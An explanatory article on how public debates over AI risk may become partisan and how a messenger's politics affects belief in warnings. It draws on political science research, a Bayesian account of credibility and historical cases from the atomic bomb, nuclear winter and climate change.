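# Political polarisation over AI risk, and how technologists' politics affect belief in their warnings

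## How a public debate becomes partisan and why the speaker matters

Political polarisation over AI risk is disagreement along party lines about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause very large harm, up to human extinction. General unease about AI is broader and includes worries about lost jobs, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. The people who warn of AI risk include prominent researchers and the heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of these people have known political loyalties. Most members of the public cannot check a claim about future AI systems themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and the same warning can persuade a listener when it comes from one person but not another.

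Political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades how public debates become partisan and why the speaker matters, usually on subjects other than AI and mostly in the United States. Their work provides the terms used in the debate over AI. They still disagree about whether it is unreasonable to dismiss a warning because of its source.

### Divided opinions and divided feelings

Issue polarisation means that the parties' supporters move apart in their views on a question. The usual measure is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agreed with a statement, the gap would be 20 points. A gap counts as polarisation only if it widens over time. Gaps range from almost nothing on regulating AI to between 65 and 76 points on some American issues, according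 to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* (2026).

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard measure, a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The difference between the two ratings rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, because Americans rated the other party lower, not because they rated their own higher. This dislike also affects decisions unrelated to government. When researchers asked people to choose between two school pupils for a scholarship, about 80% of partisans picked the pupil from their own party, and most still did so when the other pupil had clearly better grades.

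Iyengar and colleagues distinguish polarisation in the form of dislike from polarisation over policy, and note that the first can grow while the second shrinks. A small partisan gap on AI is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because two groups that agree about AI may still distrust each other, and that distrust can later divide them over the issue.

### How a new issue divides

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may follow. Clean tests of its effect outside the laboratory are rare, because somebody must have measured opinion before the leaders took sides. New Zealand's flag debate allowed one such test. *If They Say “Yes,” We Say “No”* used surveys of about 6,800 people in 2013, before there was any proposal to change the national flag, and in 2016, after the National Party's prime minister, John Key, had championed a new flag and the Labour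 Party had fought it. The cues pushed the two parties' voters apart on whether to change the flag.

Political cues can turn people against a policy as well as win their support. For *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Nicholson ran survey experiments around the 2008 presidential election that attached the names of John McCain and Barack Obama to policies. A candidate's endorsement did not win over his own party's supporters, but it pushed the other party's supporters the opposite way. Party labels apparently did not have this effect.

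Something similar may have happened with climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that scepticism about climate science moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. On this account, Republican voters were reacting against Democrats who had taken up the cause. Because the correlation could not show which caused which, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which gave further support. Not every divide over science starts with political leaders, though. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news strongly predicted conservatives' doubts about climate change but did not predict their doubts about evolution.

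An issue can also become partisan when someone links it to a subject on which the parties already disagree, such as criminal justice or consumer protection. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how American state legislatures handled AI between 2019 and 2022, using a survey of 129 legislators and four case studies of enacted laws. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial presented it as a general question of how to govern AI, and kept it out of the partisan dispute over criminal justice reform. The cash bail industry, which the software threatened, had its own reasons to want regulation. The bill passed with bipartisan support. The study is better evidence of how agreement came about than of how often it failed, because the case studies cover only enacted laws and only about 2% of the invited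 legislators answered the survey.

Concerns about jobs can also tie AI to party politics. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reported on Sophie Borwein and colleagues' survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. Respondents' beliefs about whom AI would help or hurt economically already lined up with their political preferences. Those beliefs are about work and prices rather than AI risk, but voters may not separate the two.

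Dislike of the people associated with an issue can make it partisan even when the parties have taken no position on it. *Affect or Ideology*, a working paper, found that people's reactions to cues from the other party depended on how much they disliked that party, not on how far their own ideology was from it. Jacobson and colleagues extend this idea to advocates, arguing that credible academics can keep the support of both parties, while advocates associated with one side, such as civil rights groups and technology executives, can provoke opposition from the other. In their survey, legislators of both parties were willing to hear from academics about the risks of AI. The claim about executives is a theoretical expectation that the survey did not test, but it is directly relevant to AI risk because executives are among the most prominent speakers on the subject.

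### Credibility and the two accounts of disbelief

Psychologists since Carl Hovland, who studied persuasion in the 1940s and 1950s, have split a speaker's credibility into expertise, the ability to know what is true, and trustworthiness, the willingness to say it. Everyone may see a leading AI researcher as an expert while half the audience still finds them untrustworthy. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) distinguish more sharply between skill, the ability to detect the truth, and bias, a tendency to express a position regardless of the evidence. A speaker's politics could affect how the audience judges either one, though the effect on perceived bias is more obvious.

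One explanation for why politics matters is motivated reasoning, in which people unconsciously interpret facts to suit a goal other than accuracy, such as staying in good standing with their group. Cultural cognition, a theory associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, applies this idea to danger and holds that people judge risks and experts in ways that fit their group's values. The other explanation is that listeners can be right, rather than biased, to discount a warning. They learn little from one they think the speaker would have given whether or not the danger was real.

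Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the second account exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds on the danger before the warning. The likelihood ratio is the chance that this speaker would warn if the danger were real, divided by the chance that the speaker would warn if it were not. A listener who starts with a 10% belief in some danger has prior odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A habitual warner warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives 0.125, which is a belief of about 11%. A reluctant warner warns 60% of the time when the danger is real and 6% of the time when it is not. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 1.11, which is a belief of about 53%. The table adds two experts for comparison,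 and all the figures are invented.

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual warner | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% |
| Reluctant warner | 60% | 6% | 10 | 53% |
| Impartial expert, right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| The same expert, but half the time warning regardless of the evidence | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 16% |

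The two experts have identical skill. Bias alone cuts the effect of the warning from 40 points to 6.

A reluctant warner gives a warning against interest, meaning that the speaker would lose something if people heeded it. The prospect of that loss keeps the speaker quiet in doubtful cases, so false alarms are rare and listeners have more reason to believe an actual alarm. Politicians can be reluctant warners too. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, recall Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who lost a 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. They suggest that Republicans who speak out on the subject may be especially persuasive because so few do it and because it can end a career. However, a reluctant warner's silence is only weak evidence that there is no danger. In the example,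 it lowers the listener's belief from 10% to about 4.5%, while the impartial expert's silence would lower it to about 1%.

People often dispute whether a warning runs against the speaker's interest. The head of a frontier lab who asks for strict rules seems to be inviting trouble for the company. A critic may answer that talk of enormous danger advertises a very powerful product, or that the executive wants regulatory capture, meaning rules that are shaped by the firms they are meant to restrain and that serve those firms. If the critic is right, the executive belongs in the first row of the table.

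Suppose a Democrat takes a technologist for a reluctant warner and a Republican takes the same technologist for a habitual one. If both start at 10%, hear the same words and apply Bayes' rule perfectly, they finish 42 points apart. To an observer this looks just like motivated reasoning, which explains why the dispute has been so hard to settle. Iyengar (2024), in *Fear and Loathing in American Politics*, cites the improvement in Donald Trump's poll numbers after his criminal indictments as a case of preferences unaffected by strong evidence. But supporters who thought the prosecutors were biased would have considered the indictments weak evidence, and polls alone cannot show which explanation is right. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, raised the same difficulty for climate research, where people may reject information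 because they dislike its conclusion or because they sincerely doubt its source.

Kahan sets out his position in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, where he describes the bias as an error in the likelihood ratio, the weight given to new evidence in Bayesian updating. A motivated listener sets that weight according to political leanings, while an unbiased one uses criteria that lead towards the truth. Detecting the bias experimentally requires a case in which the right weight is known. Michael Thaler created one for *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He asked people factual questions on politically charged topics and took each person's median guess, the figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. Each person then received a message of unknown reliability that placed the truth above or below that figure. Since they considered both equally likely,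 they should have found neither direction more believable. People still put more trust in messages that pointed in the direction they would have liked.

A newer test with real political material suggests the opposite, at least for ordinary listeners. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, relied on the fact that the order of information should not affect a rational person's final belief. They showed Americans arguments about ballot propositions and told them which party's politicians had endorsed each one, some before the arguments and some after. Endorsements had more than twice the effect of a favourable argument. If party loyalty coloured how people read the arguments, endorsements should have had more effect when they came first, but they did not. In another experiment, participants had to argue a randomly assigned side. When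 they learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to support the proposition than those arguing against, compared with nearly 12% when they knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing distorts judgement more than partisanship does, and speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to the problem than voters.

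So reasonable discounting probably explains a good part of what looks like partisan bias, though not all of it. Listeners can also be sincere in distrusting a source and still be wrong. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advice-taking*, found that Democrats gave less weight to accurate information about nonpolitical headlines when it came from a Republican, even though party has no obvious bearing on who can judge such headlines. Republicans showed no such effect. Experience can correct these mistakes. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants began with a bias towards their own side but learned to trust reliable sources from either party once they saw who had been right. They learned less well when they were more uncertain about a source's reliability. This is discouraging for AI risk, because nobody can test forecasts of human extinction over repeated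 rounds.

A warning also changes what people think of the speaker. Orchinik and colleagues asked 2,545 Americans to imagine different levels of agreement among climate scientists. As agreement rose, people on average thought the scientists more skilled but also more biased, and going from 97% to 99% agreement lowered belief in human-caused climate change for 54% of participants. This can be consistent with Bayes' rule. If the listener with a 10% belief in the danger thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a habitual or a reluctant warner, then after a warning the listener should think it 88% likely that the speaker is the habitual kind, because a doubter expects most warnings to come from habitual warners. The listener's belief in the danger rises only to 16%. Someone who already found the danger plausible would think better of the same speaker, so disagreement about a risk can grow into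 disagreement about who is honest.

### Testimony and argument

All of this concerns testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word. If an executive says that unpublished tests frightened the company's engineers, it is fair to ask about the executive's motives, because the claim rests entirely on their honesty. But if the executive publishes the tests and argues from them to a conclusion, the soundness of the argument doesn't depend on who made it. Rejecting the conclusion because of the executive's donations is then a mistake, even if the conclusion turns out to be false.

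Real warnings mix argument and testimony. An argument may depend on a premise that only an insider can confirm, and a partisan author may leave out inconvenient evidence. Suspecting either problem is a good reason to check the premises and look for missing evidence, but no reason to skip the argument.

People seem able, up to a point, to judge a message separately from their party leader's position. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. The messages worked just as well on people who knew that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. Attacking the source reduces persuasion more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short notice that the chatbot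 was biased against the participant's party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Some of that loss may have been reasonable, since a reader cannot check a chatbot's factual claims on the spot.

Distrust of a source may also fade while people still remember the message. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from "untrustworthy" sources when they first read it, but over time tended to stop connecting it with its source and so came to accept it. An experiment that measures belief right after a warning may therefore overstate how much the speaker matters in the long run.

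### How to measure a messenger effect

A messenger is the person or body to whom a claim is attributed, and a messenger effect is the change in belief caused by altering who makes a claim while its content stays the same. The simplest useful experiment has two messengers and two parties. The researcher writes one warning about AI, attributes it at random to a technologist known as a Democrat or to one known as a Republican, and asks respondents whether they believe it. These results are invented:

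| Respondents | Believe the Democratic messenger | Believe the Republican messenger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Republicans | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
| Partisan gap | 25 points | 0 points | |

With equal numbers from each party, average belief is 47.5% for the Democratic messenger and 50% for the Republican, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the messenger hardly matters. The partisan gap under a single messenger is also misleading, because it mixes reactions to the speaker with what Democrats and Republicans already thought about AI. The useful measure is the difference between the parties' responses to the change of messenger, which is +15 minus −10, or 25 points. This is also how much the partisan gap shrinks when the messenger changes. If the Republican technologist had simply been more famous or more eloquent, belief might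 have risen by 10 points in both parties. That would be a real messenger effect, but the difference between the responses would be zero because the effect would have nothing to do with politics.

Even a well-run experiment of this design has limits. Researchers can assign messengers at random but not party membership, so a difference between Republicans and Democrats might reflect age, schooling or religion. Without another group that reads the warning with no name attached, researchers can't tell whether the Republican messenger made Republicans more receptive or the Democratic one made them less so. Estimates of how much the messenger's effect differs between the parties are also imprecise. With 1,000 people split evenly across the four combinations of party and messenger, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so researchers could easily miss a true difference of 10 points.

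## Scientists who warned of catastrophe, from the atomic bomb to climate change

An experiment can hold a warning constant and change only the speaker, but it lasts minutes, while real controversies run for decades, long enough for opponents to organise and sometimes for events to show whether a warning was right. American scientists have been at the centre of three well-documented controversies, over nuclear weapons from 1945, nuclear winter in the 1980s and climate change since the late 1980s. Each time, they described a danger and many also campaigned for a policy to reduce it. People who disliked the policy then had a reason to question the scientists' politics and, in one case, whether a scientist could be trusted with secrets.

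### The atomic scientists

The first people to warn of a nuclear arms race were helping to build the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by the German-born Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a secret report for the War Department. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that America could not keep its lead for long, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years and to draw level in eight to ten. They also argued that having more bombs would not make America safe, because an enemy could hide a few in its cities and set them off together. The scientists proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.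 They thought that dropping it on Japan without warning could destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control nuclear weapons.

They said they were not authorities on national or international policy, but were speaking up because they knew of a grave danger and the rest of mankind did not. They also answered the objection that scientists who had urged the government to build the bomb were now reluctant to see it used. They had urged it because they feared Germany would build one first, and by June 1945 Germany had surrendered.

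Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born member of Franck's committee, appealed directly to the president. His first draft asked the president to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 69 co-signers and asked that Japan first get the chance to surrender on published terms. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, General Leslie Groves, the project's military chief, wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, and the FBI was already following Szilard. President Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

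Secrecy kept this dispute from voters, so nobody needed to discredit the scientists in public. In December 1945 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and other Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to bring the debate into the open. They printed the report there in May 1946, with eight changes that Manhattan Project officials had required. On the archived original, a censor had changed "million" to "thousand" in a phrase saying how many times more destructive the bomb was than a rocket bomb.

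The report's main forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But nobody could test its claim that a demonstration would have made international control more likely.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first bombs, ran into far more serious trouble. After the war he chaired the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. In October 1949 those advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, but Truman ordered one anyway. Oppenheimer had supported left-wing causes in the 1930s, and his wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party. The army knew most of this when it gave him his wartime clearance in 1943. By 1953 his past was the same, but he had opposed a weapon that powerful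 people wanted, and the country was in the middle of an anti-communist panic.

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and a review board held a closed hearing the next spring. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel more secure with public matters in other hands. On 29 June 1954 the commission voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access to restricted data (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, dissented. The commission cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as, in essence, his association with progressive causes and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

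Oppenheimer's opponents had attacked his trustworthiness, and the decision against him damaged his reputation. It also reduced his expertise, because without a clearance he could no longer see the secret evidence that any serious adviser on nuclear weapons needed.

In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary in Joe Biden's Democratic administration, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she wrote that the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own regulations. According to the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says*, she also concluded in her order that the commission's political leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in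 public debates over nuclear weapons policy. Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator, applauded the order. *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an article in the conservative magazine The American Spectator, maintained that the commission had been right to revoke the clearance.

None of this shows whether Oppenheimer was right about the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953, less than a year after the first American test. Supporters of the programme could argue that American restraint would have achieved nothing, and critics that the American effort had spurred the Soviet one.

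### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, warming the air there and cooling the Earth's surface. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published calculations of this effect in *Science* in December 1983. They estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, a small fraction of the arsenals of the time, might cause months of freezing temperatures if dropped on cities.

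Sagan, an astronomer, was probably the best-known scientist in America because of his television series *Cosmos*. He described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, nearly two months before the *Science* paper appeared. Critics objected that he had gone to the public first, although about 100 scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting that spring. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, at the height of President Reagan's military build-up, Sagan argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could set off a climatic catastrophe. He also opposed Reagan's plan for a missile defence system, and police later arrested him at protests against nuclear testing in Nevada.

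The criticism that followed mixed science and politics. Teller, by then a leading advocate of missile defence, made the fair scientific point in *Nature* in 1984 that nobody knew how much smoke would rise or how quickly rain would wash it out. In the same article he objected to using speculative theories to call for particular political action. In 1985 the conservative magazine *National Review* ran an article calling nuclear winter a scandal. Russell Seitz argued in *The National Interest* and the *Wall Street Journal* in 1986 that the theory was weakening as the models improved and that its promoters had put politics ahead of science.

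The most damaging scientific criticism came from climate modellers. The 1983 team had used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air and leaves out winds and the warmth of the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model that included both. They reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the cooling would be shorter and much milder, closer to autumn than to winter, and that the most apocalyptic outcomes had a vanishingly low probability. In 1990 the original five scientists published lower estimates of the cooling. Sagan damaged his record further in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate of much of South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and he later acknowledged the mistake.

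Better models lowered the estimates of cooling, but they did not show that the danger was imaginary, and later work has revived much of the theory. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model to simulate 150 million tonnes of smoke from a war between the United States and Russia. In the simulation, the global average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and was still about 4°C below normal after ten years. Sunlight heated the smoke, which rose far above the rain and stayed there for years, longer than the models of the 1980s had suggested.

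Scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot reached that height to cause severe cooling. Robock's group disputes the team's assumptions about how cities would burn. So Sagan was too confident in his 1983 figures, but readers would have been wrong to dismiss the whole idea because of his activism.

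### The partisan gap on climate change

Climate scientists have warned for decades that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is heating the planet. In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told the polling firm Gallup that they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming, according to *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017). George H. W. Bush, a Republican president, signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992. But the gap between the parties on Gallup's question had reached 27 points by 2001 and 44 points by 2016.

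Answers to two other Gallup questions show how the divide grew. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Effects have already begun: Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Humans are the main cause: Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
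| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 | not asked | not asked | |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 | 70% | 53% | 17 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 | 72% | 40% | 32 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | 68% | 31% | 37 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 | 84% | 43% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Since 2001, the share of Democrats who blame human activity for climate change has risen by 20 percentage points, while the share of Republicans who do has fallen by 25. Small changes from one year to the next mean little, because each poll covers only about 1,000 people. *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (Branch, 2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for the whole 2026 sample, and the margin for each party is wider.

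Congress had begun to divide earlier. Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* (Gallup, 2008) traces the split to the 1980s, when the Reagan administration began to describe environmental regulation as a burden. The parties' voting records on the environment drew further apart after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994. Voters divided more slowly, and until the mid-1990s Democrats were typically only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on environmental protection. Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found a similar delay. Voters seemed to divide over global warming only as they gained information and learned where party leaders stood.

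### Who divided the voters

Dunlap and colleagues put most of the blame on Republicans and industry. They describe a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks and media, and a few dissenting scientists. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that took off in 2009, added money and protesters. Scepticism became normal among Republican politicians and activists, and Republican voters followed them.

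Merkley and Stecula, whose experiment and polling analysis pointed to a Republican reaction against Democratic leaders, accept that this campaign may have influenced Republican officeholders. They doubt that much of it reached the public. *Unbalanced*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, summarises their findings on American news coverage from 1984 to 2014. People and groups who denied climate science appeared in at most 25% of articles on climate change. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, mostly around 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions. Stories stressing scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014.

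Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate stories around the time of the Kyoto Protocol and in over half by 2014, and most of them were Democrats. At times more than half of climate stories mentioned a leading Democrat, while the share that mentioned a leading Republican eventually fell below 10%. At least 90% of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or action to limit warming. Fewer than 20% of Republicans' messages cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president, but more than 40% opposed the science or climate policy during Barack Obama's second term.

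The most prominent Democrat was Al Gore, the former vice president and 2000 presidential candidate, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of the main television networks' climate reports and more than half of Fox News's climate stories. About 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him. He also shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. This must have strengthened the association between the science and a Democratic politician.

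Merkley and Stecula also found that dissenting experts appeared in about 40% of the stories on genetically modified food and nuclear energy that quoted an expert, but in only 17% of those on climate change. If coverage of dissenters were enough to split the parties, genetically modified food should have split them more than climate change did, but it has not.

Still, how often a message appears is a poor guide to how much it persuades. A count of newspaper and television stories also misses talk radio, where the conservative host Rush Limbaugh attacked climate science from the 1990s on. And a campaign could work mainly by persuading politicians to take a position that their voters then adopted, in which case few voters would need to hear from a think tank directly.

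The timing of the polarisation does not fit a simple story in which Gore's film caused it. In March 2006, shortly before the film's release, 45% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. A year later, just after the film had won an Academy Award, the figure was 46%. The partisan gap on whether the news exaggerated the problem had already grown from 10 points in 1997 to 38 in 2004. The steepest fall in Republican belief came later, from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009 and 29% in 2010. Between the 2008 and 2009 polls, Obama won the presidency and the economy fell into a deep recession. The Tea Party's campaign against climate legislation got going mostly after the 2009 poll, so it can't explain the drop between 2008 and 2009.

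A sympathetic Republican leader did not prevent the fall either. John McCain, the party's presidential nominee in 2008, had proposed laws to limit carbon emissions, and Dunlap wondered that spring whether Republican voters would follow him. Within a year they had moved away from his position. But McCain lost the election, and a defeated candidate may have little influence on his own party.

A third explanation is that Republicans objected to the proposed solutions, which usually meant regulation, taxes or international agreements. People who dislike those policies have a motive to doubt the problem that seems to require them. In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this idea, which they called solution aversion, by showing people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with different solutions attached. When the solution was government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed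 that temperatures would rise as much as stated, compared with 55% when the solution relied on the free market. Only the solution changed, so the experiment shows that a partisan gap can grow even when the messenger stays the same.

Some Republicans seem to support international action on climate change even though they don't think it is doing Americans much harm. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults, reported in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), only 22% of Republicans, including independents who lean towards the party, said that climate change was harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 68% of Democrats. But 54% of Republicans supported taking part in international efforts against it.

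### Evidence from changes in opinion over time

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined many polls into one measure of public concern for each quarter from 2002 to 2010 and looked for factors that moved with it. Political leaders' cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely followed what leaders were doing and how the economy was going. Publicising scientific findings had a minimal effect. Leaders' cues and the economy still mattered when the series was extended to the end of 2013. This supports the view that politicians drive opinion on climate change, but because the measure covers the whole public, it can't show whether Republicans were following their own leaders or reacting against Democratic ones.

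Carmichael and colleagues therefore built a separate index for each party from 145 polls taken between 2001 and 2014. They compared changes in each index with changes in how often particular news sources covered climate change. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much something typically varies. The first figure means that when coverage in the *New York Times* rose by one standard deviation, Democrats' concern tended to rise by 0.59 standard deviations.

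| Source of climate coverage | Democrats' concern | Republicans' concern |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +0.59 | no clear link |
| ABC, CBS and NBC | no clear link | +0.74 |
| PBS, the public television network | +0.54 | −0.74 |
| Rush Limbaugh | +0.39 | −0.24 |
| NPR, the public radio network | +0.51 | no clear link |
| Popular science magazines | +0.42 | no clear link |

Carmichael and colleagues see signs of a backlash in both parties. Republicans became less concerned when PBS, which they regard as a more progressive network, covered climate change more, and Democrats became more concerned when Limbaugh covered it more. Republicans' concern rose with coverage on the commercial networks, which suggests that they may respond to coverage they consider neutral. Limbaugh's coverage was linked with lower concern among Republicans, which counts against the view that sceptics hardly reached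 the public. Coverage on Fox News had no clear link with concern in either party.

These results are tentative because the researchers had only 54 quarters of data, too few to test all the influences together, and counted stories without measuring their content. Limbaugh may simply have talked more about the climate when it was in the news, in which case Democrats were reacting to the news rather than to him. The equal and opposite results for PBS and the commercial networks are also uncertain, because their coverage probably rose and fell together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Among Republicans, economic conditions and war deaths accounted for more of the variation in concern than any group of media sources did. The clearest link was with unemployment, as Republicans' concern fell when unemployment rose. The recession is therefore a serious alternative to explanations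 of the drop after 2008 that rely on messengers alone.

### Why the speaker is hard to isolate

Three cases are a small sample, and they are famous because the warnings led to bitter political fights. A fairer sample would include warnings that did not. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted at first, but the Reagan administration negotiated a treaty to limit the gases in 1987, and the Senate approved it the next year by 83 votes to none. Industry was by then developing substitutes, so the remedy was fairly cheap. Republicans of the period did not reject every environmental warning from scientists, as nuclear winter and climate change alone might suggest.

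Hindsight also affects how people judge the scientists who gave the warnings. Those who had to decide whether to believe Oppenheimer and Sagan did not know that the government would later vacate the decision against Oppenheimer, or that Sagan's forecast about Kuwait would prove wrong. Knowing this now makes it easy to condemn Oppenheimer's treatment and to mock Sagan's forecast.

The hardest problem is that the speaker's politics and the policy at stake changed together. Oppenheimer's left-wing past became a public issue after he opposed the hydrogen bomb. Sagan called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons while a Republican president was building more of them. In 1997 Gore became closely associated with a treaty to cut emissions while conservative commentators were attacking the treaty and the science behind it. A Republican who grew sceptical that year might have been reacting to Gore, following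 the commentators or objecting to the cost, and polls cannot be used to separate these causes. Experiments with Republican and Democratic climate messengers come closer to doing so.

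## What experiments found about a messenger's politics, 2007 to 2025

Experiments published between 2007 and 2025 tested how a messenger's politics affect an audience, on subjects such as nanotechnology, vaccines and climate change. Nearly all used American participants. People give more credit to speakers who seem to share their values or party, and scientists who openly take a party's side can lose a good deal of trust on the other side. Arguments still persuade people whose party leader disagrees. Some of the most striking results come from a single research group.

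### Nanotechnology, a danger few people had heard of

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2006 more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, so researchers could observe people forming their first opinions of it. Dan Kahan's group at Yale sorted people by two scales of values. Hierarchical individualists favour clear lines of authority and dislike interference with private choices. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and put the needs of the group first. The theory of cultural cognition predicts that hierarchical individualists will doubt claims that a technology is dangerous, because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. It predicts that egalitarian communitarians will believe the same claims easily.

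Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested the prediction on about 1,850 adults. They gave roughly 1,500 of them a bare definition of nanotechnology, and the other 350 the definition plus one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning that the benefits outweighed the risks. The two groups had almost identical averages, 2.66 and 2.65, but within them scores moved in opposite directions depending on people's cultural values. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it.

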